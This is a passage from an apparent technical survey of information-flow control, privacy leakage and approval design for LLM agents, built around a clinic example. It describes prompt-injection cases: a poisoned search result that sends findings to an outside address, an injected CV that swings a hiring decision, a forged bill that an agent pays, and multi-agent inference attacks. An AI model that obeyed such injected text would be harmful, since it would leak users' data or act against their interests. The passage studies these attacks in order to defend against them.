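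NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues built to audit completed runs, looks for influence in the agent's log. It first compares the source with the outgoing text, using shared words and a numerical measure of similar meaning. If it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would still have made the call without the source. In one test case, a poisoned search result contained an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside address before continuing. The findings came from elsewhere, so comparing texts would miss the connection. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral content, and if the agent no longer calls the outside address, it records the search result as the cause.

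On Cai and colleagues' benchmark, 92.1% of the flows that NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets, which favours it. The baseline also tracks paths rather than content, so it would flag a harmless memo based on a web page just as readily as one that passed on a secret. Flagging the harmless memo is a mistake in an audit but may be reasonable caution in a system that blocks leaks.

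Geometric Information Flow (GIF) instead measures influence inside the model. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much small changes to one passage's embeddings would shift the probabilities of the model's next token. If the probabilities hardly move, the output reveals little about the passage.

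GIF expresses the result in bits by treating the model, close to the current prompt, as a noisy communication channel. The information that such a channel carries is

½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ)

where A describes how sensitive the output is to each change, τ is the size of the changes, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. If the passage can change in only one direction, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + τa²), where a is a single number for the sensitivity. With τ = 1, a sensitivity of 0 gives 0 bits, 1 gives 0.5 bits and 7 gives about 2.8 bits.

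In one example, an agent screened a job applicant whose CV contained a prompt injection, and recommended the applicant, contrary to the employer's criteria. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence to the injection, 27 to the employer's instructions and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could treat this as a violation, because untrusted text influenced the decision more than the employer's instructions did.

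Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three benchmarks with six open models. They report that it found nearly all the harmful flows and consistently did better than methods based on attention scores, which include one of RTBAS's screeners. A high detection rate can still come with many false alarms, and GIF works best when a second model reviews the passages it flags. With GIF's help, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than one-eightieth of the cost. But this combination depends on a model's judgment, as any other model-based check does.

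GIF's proof covers only small changes around one fixed prompt, and only if the model behaves smoothly there. Replacing "dialysis" with "physiotherapy" is a jump from one embedding to another, which may lie far outside that region. Štorek and colleagues say that the result is "not a verification of any deployed model". They also found in experiments that a small model's estimates carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which would help a clinic that has no access to its model's internals, but the proof doesn't cover this finding. GIF is therefore useful for deciding which messages deserve a closer look, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a message is safe to release.

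### What noninterference adds

Noninterference would rule out implicit flows altogether. For secrecy, it means if two runs differ only in their secrets, someone without clearance sees the same results from both. For trust, it means changing the untrusted inputs can't change any result labelled trusted.

Garby and colleagues prove a version of this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value and conversation has a label, and the interpreter updates the labels at each step, including in code that a model writes during the run. Language models are random, so two runs with identical inputs can give different results, and the proof compares the probabilities of those results.

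Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities of a public result x under two different secrets. The program satisfies the property if there is a third set of numbers, ω, such that

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, and the sum of all ω(x) is at most 1.

Suppose an agent offers a patient a morning or an afternoon slot, and some runs never finish.

| Outcome | Patient on dialysis | Patient not on dialysis | Smallest possible ω |
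|---|---|---|---|
| Morning slot | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Afternoon slot | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| No result | 20% | 20% | Not counted |

The last column adds up to 90%, so this program satisfies the definition. If patients not on dialysis got an afternoon slot 55% of the time and no result 5% of the time, the sum would be 105% and the program would not satisfy it.

The definition allows the two sets of probabilities to differ only if some runs don't finish. Runs that a policy check stops count as unfinished. When every run finishes, each set adds up to 100%, and a suitable ω exists only if the two sets are identical. More generally, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities can't exceed the average chance of getting no result. In the table, half the sum is 10% and the average chance is 20%.

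To prove that every LLMbda program has this property, Garby and colleagues imagine a second interpreter that skips each computation as soon as it becomes secret and uses a dummy value instead. The secret can't affect the second interpreter's public results. This interpreter also gives each public result at least as high a probability as the real one does, because it never gets stuck in a secret computation. Its probabilities therefore serve as ω for any pair of secrets. Garby and colleagues checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs the agents.

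Noninterference rules out several things at the clinic that control-flow integrity permits.

| Event | Control-flow integrity | Noninterference in LLMbda |
|---|---|---|
| A letter adds a cancellation to the plan | Ruled out | Ruled out if the cancellation tool requires trusted input |
| A letter changes the address in a planned email | Permitted | Ruled out if the email tool requires a trusted address |
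| The diagnosis determines whether a public message goes out | Permitted | Ruled out |
| The diagnosis determines whether the run finishes | Permitted | Permitted |
| The diagnosis affects how long the run takes | Permitted | Not covered |

The proof compares only the final conversation and result, so it doesn't cover running time or the number of requests, which a model provider could count. If an outside program repeatedly restarts the agent and watches whether it finishes, the permitted leak can again add up. The theorem also assumes that every data source is part of the program, whereas a real clinic connects to outside services. Someone still has to label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks.

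LLMbda lets a program endorse untrusted data. Endorsing a value removes its protection against untrusted influence, but Garby and colleagues prove that it can't expose secrets. RANDORI's planner may write endorsements into its plan, but only before the agent has read any outside data.

In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, RANDORI failed to resist the attack in two of 1,296 attacked runs. That result overstates the labels' effect. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain, and separating the planner from untrusted data usually stops such attacks without any labels. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 harmless runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison covers only 16 different tasks, and RANDORI enforced only some of CaMeL's policies.

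Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a bill from a file and pay it. The attacker had replaced the bill with a false one, and the plan had endorsed the file's contents. Without the endorsement, the payment tool would have rejected the false bill, but also the genuine one.

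## What leaks when every single message is permitted?

Noninterference protects only values that someone has labelled secret. A recipient can work out a secret by combining several facts it was allowed to have.

Suppose a company with 10,000 employees runs an anonymous staff survey. One agent holds each respondent's department, another holds their age band, and a third holds their site. The company considers each fact harmless, so it allows all three agents to share theirs with a fourth agent that analyses the answers.

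| What the analysis agent knows about a respondent | Employees who match, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 |
| Department (one of 50) | 200 |
| Department and age band (one of 10) | 20 |
| Department, age band and site (one of 20) | 1 |

These averages assume that the three attributes are independent and evenly spread. Even then, chance would leave some combinations empty and put several people in others. About 37% of employees would be alone in their combination, and another 55% would share it with only one or two colleagues. In a real company the attributes are often related. If a whole department works at one site, learning the site adds nothing once the department is known. But someone in a tiny department may be identifiable from only one or two facts.

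*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, calls this compositional leakage because the secret can be worked out only by combining two or more releases. It uses the term inference when a single response is enough. The remark that a patient "needs three long hospital visits a week" is an inference leak, and a good enough judge could catch it. In the survey example, no single message gives anyone away.

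### Why checks and labels let it through

Let S be a secret and M₁ and M₂ two messages. The mutual information I(S; M) is the average number of bits by which reading M reduces a reader's uncertainty about S. Together, the messages reveal

I(S; M₁, M₂) = I(S; M₁) + I(S; M₂ | M₁)

where the last term is what M₂ reveals to someone who has already read M₁. A message check that sees only M₂ can assess I(S; M₂) at best, which may be close to zero when the last term is large. For example, one agent reports that patient 4417 is on dialysis, and another reports that patient 4417 is Anna. Neither message links Anna to dialysis, but the pair does.

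Fixed labels have a different weakness because the rule for combining them wrongly treats a combination as no more sensitive than its parts. The analysis agent may read department, age band and site, so when the software applies this rule correctly and joins their labels, the agent may also read all three together.

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only one of nine kinds of mechanism to cover both compositional leakage and inference across a session, and they recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced mechanism. The recommendation makes sense when the pieces already carry a restrictive label, as when two agents each send half of a confidential record, but it doesn't help with fields that someone has cleared one by one. They themselves call composition the most important technical gap in the field.

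### Agents that hold one piece each

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents can recognise when an answer would give an attacker the last piece needed to infer a secret. They define compositional leakage as recovering a sensitive fact that no agent holds by combining answers that look harmless individually. In one example, an attacker collects customer names, purchases and insurance claims from different agents. The combined records show that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests that he is checking himself for one.

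The test had 119 scenarios and included both harmful and harmless questions. Both kinds required combining several agents' answers, so an agent that refused everything would do badly. Qwen3-32B played the attacker and was given a correct plan of which agents to ask and what to ask them, so the results are close to the worst case as far as the attacker's planning is concerned.

Each cell below shows the share of harmful questions on which the attacker failed, followed by the share of harmless questions that succeeded.

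| What the defending agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned from their own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| Also had a history of past queries | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also estimated what the questioner already knew | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
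| Voted several times, one agent alone | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Pooled their histories and voted together | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, Qwen's two figures add up to exactly 100%, as do Gemini's, which means harmful questions succeeded as often as harmless ones. There is therefore no sign that these agents could tell them apart. The measure counts any failure to find the secret, so some of the attacker's failures were probably its own errors.

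Giving the agents the list and the history helped GPT-5 a great deal but barely helped Qwen and Gemini. Those two improved sharply when the prompt made them estimate what the questioner already knew, but they then refused more harmless questions. Having the agents consult one another preserved more useful work. That method may succeed partly because a single objection is enough to block an answer, since one agent voting repeatedly under the same rule also blocked most attacks.

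In the best result, agents using Gemini and consultation both answered the harmless question and protected the secret in only 61.8% of paired cases. All of these defences are instruction-based controls, and all but the first required someone to list the sensitive combinations beforehand.

### What a chain of agents can add

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which Lahjouji and Colaco cite, analyse pipelines in which each agent passes its output to the next. Agent i has a private secret Sᵢ and produces the output Oᵢ. If each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own secret, their theorem limits what the final output reveals about all N secrets:

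I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

For four agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, the limit is (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) × 0.1 = 1.5 bits. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent and that an earlier secret can reach later agents only through the messages passed down the chain.

The doubling suggests that leaks grow as agents process them, but processing alone can't have that effect. If an agent computes O from a message M and has no other source related to the secret S, then

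I(S; O) ≤ I(S; M)

This is the data-processing inequality. An agent can summarise, translate or reason about a message, but its output can't reveal more about S than the message did. An agent that deduces that someone is on dialysis from "three long hospital visits a week" hasn't added information about S, because mutual information already counts everything an ideal reader could deduce.

The doubling comes from the order in which the proof adds up the secrets. Starting from the last secret gives a tighter limit:

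I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = Σ I(O_N; Sᵢ | Sᵢ₊₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ Σ εᵢ

The middle inequality holds because Sᵢ affects the final output only through Oᵢ, and because the later secrets are independent of both. These conditions hold if the agents' other inputs are independent of the secrets and of one another. The limit for the four agents is then 0.4 bits instead of 1.5. In a chain like this, limits on each agent can guarantee privacy for the whole pipeline, contrary to Asif and Amiri's conclusion.

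Permitted messages can still lead to a leak when a later agent has another source of information. If an agent receives the report about patient 4417 and can also open the patient register, its output can name Anna and reveal her diagnosis, even though the message alone revealed almost nothing about her. Most real pipelines have shared memory, databases or web search, so they don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

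Asif and Amiri also trained small open models to reveal less about their secrets. They tested Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on medical questions. As the pipeline grew from two agents to five, the average estimated leak per agent rose from 0.49 to 1.05 without the training and from 0.06 to 0.14 with it. These figures measure what each agent reveals about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given, so the first increase does not confirm the theorem, although Asif and Amiri read it that way. In the two-agent pipeline, the training raised the share of cases in which an attacker failed to infer the secret from 42% to 81%, but lowered success on harmless questions from 95% to 89%.

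### Remembering what has already gone out

Software needs a record of earlier messages to catch a leak that builds up over several of them. GAAP, a system for personal assistants described in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026), keeps such a record. In the paper's example, a user has an assistant check in for a flight and later asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend.

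1. The assistant's plan refers to the passport number by name. GAAP fetches the value and labels it.
2. Before sending it to the airline, GAAP looks for a saved permission covering that item and that recipient. If it finds none, it asks the user and saves the answer.
3. GAAP records the item, the recipient, the time and the contents of the call in a disclosure log.
4. When the confirmation arrives, GAAP finds in the log that the airline has the passport number, so it labels the confirmation as possibly containing it.
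5. Before emailing the confirmation, GAAP checks whether the friend may receive the passport number.

The log restores labels that would otherwise disappear when an outside service stores data and returns it later. It also works across separate tasks that run days apart.

Stanley and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GAAP blocked them all. Conseca and a model acting as judge each let five of the seven kinds succeed on some tasks. Users had to answer 1.5 questions per task with GAAP, compared with 0.2 with Conseca. Without GAAP's saved permissions, they would have had to answer 3.8.

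However, GAAP doesn't check combinations of items. Each permission covers one item and one recipient. If someone has approved department, age band and site for the analysis agent on three different days, GAAP will send all three for the next respondent without prompting them again. Saved permissions therefore remove a chance for a person to notice the combination. The log contains the information needed to detect it, but Stanley and colleagues use the log to label returned data and for audits.

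### Rules about combinations

A rule about combinations could use the same log. Let H be the set of fields a recipient already has about a person, and m the set of fields in a new message about that person. The software blocks the message if H ∪ m contains a forbidden set. If the company forbids {department, age band, site}, the analysis agent can have any two of the three.

H must include what every agent has sent, because an attacker can ask a different agent for each piece. Recipients that share a memory must also share one H. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that uses a session's history to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee holds only if the software approves or rejects actions one at a time, as with an allowance shared between two buying agents.

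Someone still has to list the forbidden sets of fields. A record with 20 fields has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and few people could say which identify a patient. The order of requests also matters, because the analysis agent might receive two fields of a forbidden triple and then be refused the third when it needs it.

The company could instead have the software count how many employees match and refuse to send a field when the number would fall below five. This avoids the list, but a refusal then reveals that the respondent belongs to a small group, which a refusal based only on field names doesn't reveal.

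### A budget for each recipient

A budget limits the total information a recipient can learn, whichever fields it asks for. Identifying one employee among 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The department supplies 5.6 bits, the age band 3.3 and the site 4.3. With a budget of 9 bits, the analysis agent could learn the department and age band, which narrow the candidates to 20 people on average. Adding the site would exceed the budget.

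Deducting a fixed number of bits per field underestimates how much rare values reveal. Membership of a five-person department reveals log₂(10,000 ÷ 5), or about 11 bits, which exceeds the whole budget. Deducting bits based on the actual value fixes this, but refusals then reveal information again. ToolFence, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, sets budgets for tool calls, which are easier to count. But limiting calls is a poor way to limit information, since one call can send an entire record.

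The 9-bit budget also fails if the analysis agent already knows the site, perhaps from an email signature. The site has 500 employees, and 50 departments and 10 age bands make 500 combinations, so the permitted fields again narrow the match to one person on average.

Differential privacy doesn't require guessing what a recipient knows. It adds random noise to published results so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This limit holds whatever the recipient has learned elsewhere, but the values of ε add up across releases. Thirty releases with ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 3, which allows a factor of about 20, so the software has to limit the number of releases.

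Adding noise suits the clinic manager's totals. Even if every total must cover at least three patients, someone could compare Monday's total of 41 dialysis patients with Tuesday's 42 and infer that the only patient who registered in between is on dialysis. Noise can hide that difference, but it can't protect the insurance agent's message, which has to include an exact diagnosis. Lahjouji and Colaco list tracking a privacy budget across an agent's whole session as an open problem.

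| Remedy | What it needs to know about outside information |
|---|---|
| Disclosure log | Anything the recipient learned by another route, because the log won't contain it |
| Forbidden combinations | Which fields the recipient could get elsewhere to complete a set |
| Budget in bits | How many people remain possible, given what the recipient already knows |
| Differential privacy | Nothing, but it provides only noisy statistics |

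The clinic's policy lets the calendar show a patient's name and appointment time. If the clinic's website lists a kidney specialist as the only doctor on Thursday afternoons, anyone who can read the calendar can infer that a patient booked for then is coming about their kidneys. A log of the agents' messages wouldn't show this leak, because it depends on the rota the clinic published. The clinic could guard against it by having a specialist in another field work the same afternoon, or by showing calendar readers only that the slot is taken.

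## What does strict enforcement cost, and how is lost work recovered?

Label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block useful work, is worse in a pipeline because agents pass labels to one another along with their results. Suppose six agents each make one tool call, in order from 1 to 6, and only call 2 reads sensitive data. Each agent receives the results it needs just before its call and keeps the most restrictive label it has encountered.

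The agents can send results to one another directly or through a hub, an orchestrator that relays everything and remembers what it has relayed.

| Call | Result it needs | Label with direct links | Label with a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 2 | None | Restricted | Restricted |
| 3 | Call 1 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 4 | Call 3 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
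| 5 | Call 2 | Restricted | Restricted |
| 6 | Call 4 | Unrestricted | Restricted |

With direct links, two of the six calls run under a restrictive label, and both involve the sensitive data. Using the hub adds a third, call 6, which doesn't involve that data. The hub picks up the label when it relays the result of call 2 to agent 5, then adds it to the result of call 4 when relaying that to agent 6.

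The number of affected calls also depends on timing. If the hub relayed each result as soon as it arrived, call 4 would also become restricted. If agent 6 made its call before agent 5 did, the hub would still be unrestricted and only two calls would be affected. An orchestrator running CaMeL would avoid the problem because it tracks each result separately.

### Can a better layout prevent it?

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 calls with random dependencies, divided among five agents. They compared several networks, including a star with one hub, a hierarchy with managers, a ring, and a mesh in which every agent can reach every other. They measured lost utility as the share of calls that read sensitive data or ran under a restrictive label. To find the loss that a better layout could avoid,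 they subtracted the share that remained when every necessary link was direct.

With four sensitive calls, the avoidable loss was about 5 percentage points for the star (one call in a 20-call task), 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal network. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between lost utility and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. Denser networks therefore nearly always lost less, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much less.

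Using more agents also reduced the total loss, because each agent has its own context. But a full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links to monitor, so going from five agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Random networks with about 30% of the links came close to the mesh's performance. Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped, although it increased the avoidable part of the loss in networks without direct links.

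Separation protects data by removing links, so adding links conflicts with it. The clinic may prefer to accept some label creep rather than add a new route between the patient record and the scheduling agent.

The simulation didn't run a language model, and its loss measure is a proxy because a call under a restrictive label may still go ahead, as when the insurance agent sends a diagnosis to the insurer. The results therefore show which layouts spread labels, but not how many tasks would fail. Even the ideal network had some loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that pipelines also need a way to relax labels.

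### How much work the checks stop

The losses are larger in tests with real models. On AgentDojo, SPA's label checks nearly halved task completion and cut the share of runs that reached plan execution from about 81% to 37%. The checks rejected about 53% of runs. Girrens and Wang don't let the planner revise a rejected plan, because it could keep changing an unsafe plan until it passed.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison between agents with and without label checks is unfair to the checks, because it gives the protected agent no human help but lets the unprotected agent act as if someone had approved every step. Many real agents ask for approval before consequential actions, whereas an agent with label checks has to ask only when a call breaks the policy.

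Measured this way, basic label checks reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. These tests contained no attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request, so they measure how often the agent interrupts the user but not whether the user answers correctly.

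### Releasing data by rule

A declassification rule can restore blocked work without interrupting anyone. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, repeats a standard classification from earlier security research that sorts such rules by what they release, who may release it, where and when. The clinic's exception for the insurer's reply could specify all four: the insurance agent may release exactly "covered" or "not covered" to the scheduling agent while a booking is open.

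This works because ordinary code can recognise the two permitted answers. A rule that releases a summary if it no longer identifies the patient depends on the summary's meaning, which designers often use a model to judge. In FLOWSEAL, the model that checks content can permit a release, but Shim and colleagues restrict its output to a single word, "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could itself reveal protected information. Štorek and colleagues also let a model make the final decision, since private information may be necessary for the task and untrusted text may be harmless.

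*Agent libOS* gives models less power, letting them block a release or refer it to someone else but not permit it. Similarly, *SafeFlow* (2026) requires several conditions to hold at once, and a model's explanation can't authorise release on its own. This arrangement is safer for the clinic because a mistaken approval does no harm unless the fixed rules also permit the release. If a model has the final say, one mistake can cause a leak.

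### Endorsing data or approving calls

Endorsement raises the trust level of data, much as declassification lowers its secrecy level. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential tool call. Without endorsement, the agent has to ask the user about every call. If the user endorses the email as trusted, the agent can read it and complete all ten tasks after asking only once.

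But if an attacker has added an eleventh task, a user who says yes to that one question approves it too. A user who approved each call separately would have a chance to notice it. Similarly, RANDORI paid a false bill because its plan had endorsed everything in the file.

Narrower endorsement would limit the damage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as trusting selected data for a defined purpose. An email endorsed only as a list of meetings to book couldn't authorise a payment. Girrens and Wang suggest separate trust requirements for each argument of a tool call, so an agent could use an invoice's description but reject its account number.

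Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia. They argue that whether to release private information depends so much on the situation that the user should approve each call. Approving each call avoids overly broad releases but relies on users to read what they approve.

### How carefully people approve

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

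A controlled study in the same report provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

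In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to their files.

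Even an attentive person may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

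Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
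| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval: a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). With each display, 7 of the 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps got through.

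Half of the requests these reviewers saw were unsafe, and they made only 12 decisions. A clinic employee who saw one unsafe request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them. The display also depends on software that tracks how each file was made. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of violations, so reviewers would sometimes get no warning.

People may pay closer attention when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked to approve each action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference could be that users disagree with how a plan does the work, not that they are checking more carefully for safety.

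### APPA: recovering without restricting the main agent

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a blocked agent a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent can't unblock a message by reading more data, because combining labels never adds a permitted reader or raises the level of trust.

Depending on why it refused a call, APPA can offer several remedies:

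- The agent can complete a required step, such as recording a clearance before emailing a contract.
- An authority can approve the exact call. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or a model, and its powers have limits set in advance.
- An approved program can transform the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent can do the restricted reading in a disposable branch.

An authority's approval doesn't change any labels and expires when the call ends, so the agent can't use it to send something else. APPA also checks each call against the label the call would produce. If it checked only the label from before the call, a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one operation would be allowed to send the email.

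A branch is a temporary, separately labeled copy of the agent's conversation. Suppose the intake agent needs to know whether a patient needs a morning appointment for a fasting blood test.

1. The intake agent opens a branch and fixes the form of its answer, "morning required: yes or no".
2. The branch starts with the intake agent's conversation and label. It reads the restricted record and picks up the record's label.
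3. The branch returns "yes". APPA checks the form and discards the rest of the branch's conversation.
4. A release rule written by the clinic lets this answer reach the scheduling agent. The intake agent's own label doesn't change.

The intake agent can now request a morning appointment without having read the record. APPA's strictest return form allows yes/no answers, numbers within limits and choices from fixed lists, but no free text. These restricted answers resemble a quarantined model's fixed answers, except that an ordinary agent can open a branch when it needs one.

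As with a quarantined model, requiring a fixed form doesn't guarantee a true answer, and even a true "yes" reveals something about the record. Step 4 therefore needs its own rule. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

### How well APPA recovered work

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, half of which used a prompt that encouraged agents to follow instructions found in data. Task completion ranged from 64.2% to 91%, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

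The high end comes from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that the researchers designed to exercise APPA's own mechanisms. Averaged over the models and prompts, APPA completed 89.2% of runs with enforcement on and 91.0% with it off. With enforcement off, attacks succeeded in 32.8% of runs. Two FIDES configurations completed only 36–46%, but the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself because the researchers' policies for it omitted many of the restrictions the tasks required.

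The drop in completed runs was larger on AgentThreatBench, which other researchers wrote. APPA completed 70.8% of runs on average, while unprotected agents completed 90.0%. Scoring may account for about 12 points of that 19-point gap, because in three tasks APPA usually returned a correct answer in a fixed form while the scorer looked for an exact phrase.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing branches from APPA reduced Bench-Corp completion from 88.0% to 56.5%. Keeping branches but removing the list of remedies reduced it to 35.0%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so blocking was enough for security in these tests, but the agent needed both recovery mechanisms to reach the higher completion rate.

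### Who should write the release rules

A wrong release rule can leak data even when every other part of the system works correctly. Suppose the clinic lets the insurance agent pass on "the insurer's reply" instead of only the two fixed answers. The insurer refuses cover and explains that dialysis needs prior authorisation. Following the rule, the software removes the restriction, and the scheduling agent receives the diagnosis. Later checks also allow the text because it is now labelled as permitted for that agent.

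In this case, a proof that data leaves only when a rule permits it is still valid. The release is logged as authorised, so an audit that looked only for violations would find nothing.

A rule that works for one purpose can also fail for another. Kolluri and colleagues' policy for outgoing messages permits a message if its recipients may read the data, or if only trusted information influenced the decision to send it. This stops attackers from stealing data through injected instructions. But it would let the intake agent send a diagnosis to the scheduling agent by mistake, because no untrusted text was involved.

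The person who writes a release rule should therefore have authority over the data and understand where it will go. At the clinic, that could be the privacy officer for routine disclosures and the patient for those that need consent. A developer can translate the decision into code but shouldn't make it alone. If a message combines data from two owners, both should agree to its release. APPA can require several approvals for one call. For endorsement, the person responsible for the resulting action should decide, such as the finance manager for a payment.

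Agents can propose rules but shouldn't be able to put them into effect. In APPA, the model chooses among remedies the deployer registered and can't add new ones.

The clinic also should not turn employees' past approvals into permanent rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. Rules that users write for convenience are often too broad. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which leaves it almost unrestricted.

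*Options, Not Clicks* tested a safer version of "Always Allow", in which each permission is limited to a specific boundary instead of covering everything a tool can do. The clinic could also try a proposed rule on past insurer replies before enabling it. A refusal that mentioned dialysis would show the privacy officer that the rule was too broad.

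## What do deployed systems use, and how have their controls failed?

Microsoft has added information-flow control to several tools for building and running agents, but the feature is still experimental and developers have to turn it on.

### Microsoft's label tracking

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, keeps a label for its whole context if the user turns on an experimental setting. According to Microsoft, it then enforces policies for some of GitHub's tools, but not yet for tools from other providers. GitHub's server for agents can also label the files and issues it returns if this is turned on in the settings. The labels are sent in a metadata field of the Model Context Protocol. An agent that doesn't support them can still use the server, but without the protection. Microsoft plans to propose adding labels to the protocol.

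Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, includes a fuller version. Microsoft's release announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), presents it as an implementation of FIDES. It is part of the toolkit's Python package, but a developer must add it to each agent it is meant to protect. According to Microsoft's documentation, these defaults then apply.

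| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Hide untrusted tool results from the main model | On |
| Block calls that break a policy | On |
| Ask the user instead of blocking | Off |
| Keep a log of blocked calls | On |
| Trust level of a tool result with no label | Untrusted |
| Secrecy level of a tool result with no label | Public |
| Quarantined model for reading hidden text | None until the developer supplies one |

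Microsoft's trust default for unlabelled results fails closed, so a forgotten label leads to too much blocking rather than too little. The secrecy default does not, although Microsoft describes both as failing closed. If the clinic forgot to label the results of the tool that reads patient records, the software would treat a diagnosis as public, and a tool that accepts only public data could send it out. The clinic can change this default to private. It should also set the trust default explicitly, because Microsoft's announcement listed unlabelled tools as trusted.

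Even if every handover were a tool call, Agent Framework's labels would be too coarse to express the clinic's table. The framework ranks data in three secrecy levels, and a developer can set the highest level that each tool accepts. The clinic lets the scheduling agent have a patient's preferred times but not their phone number, and the notification agent have the phone number but not the preferred times. No ranking can express this, because an agent cleared for the higher-ranked item would also be cleared for the lower one. Lists of permitted readers can express it, and Microsoft uses them in its experimental gateway.

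Microsoft acknowledges the risk of label creep, so a developer can start with enforcement off and check the log for calls the software would have blocked.

### Defaults in other products

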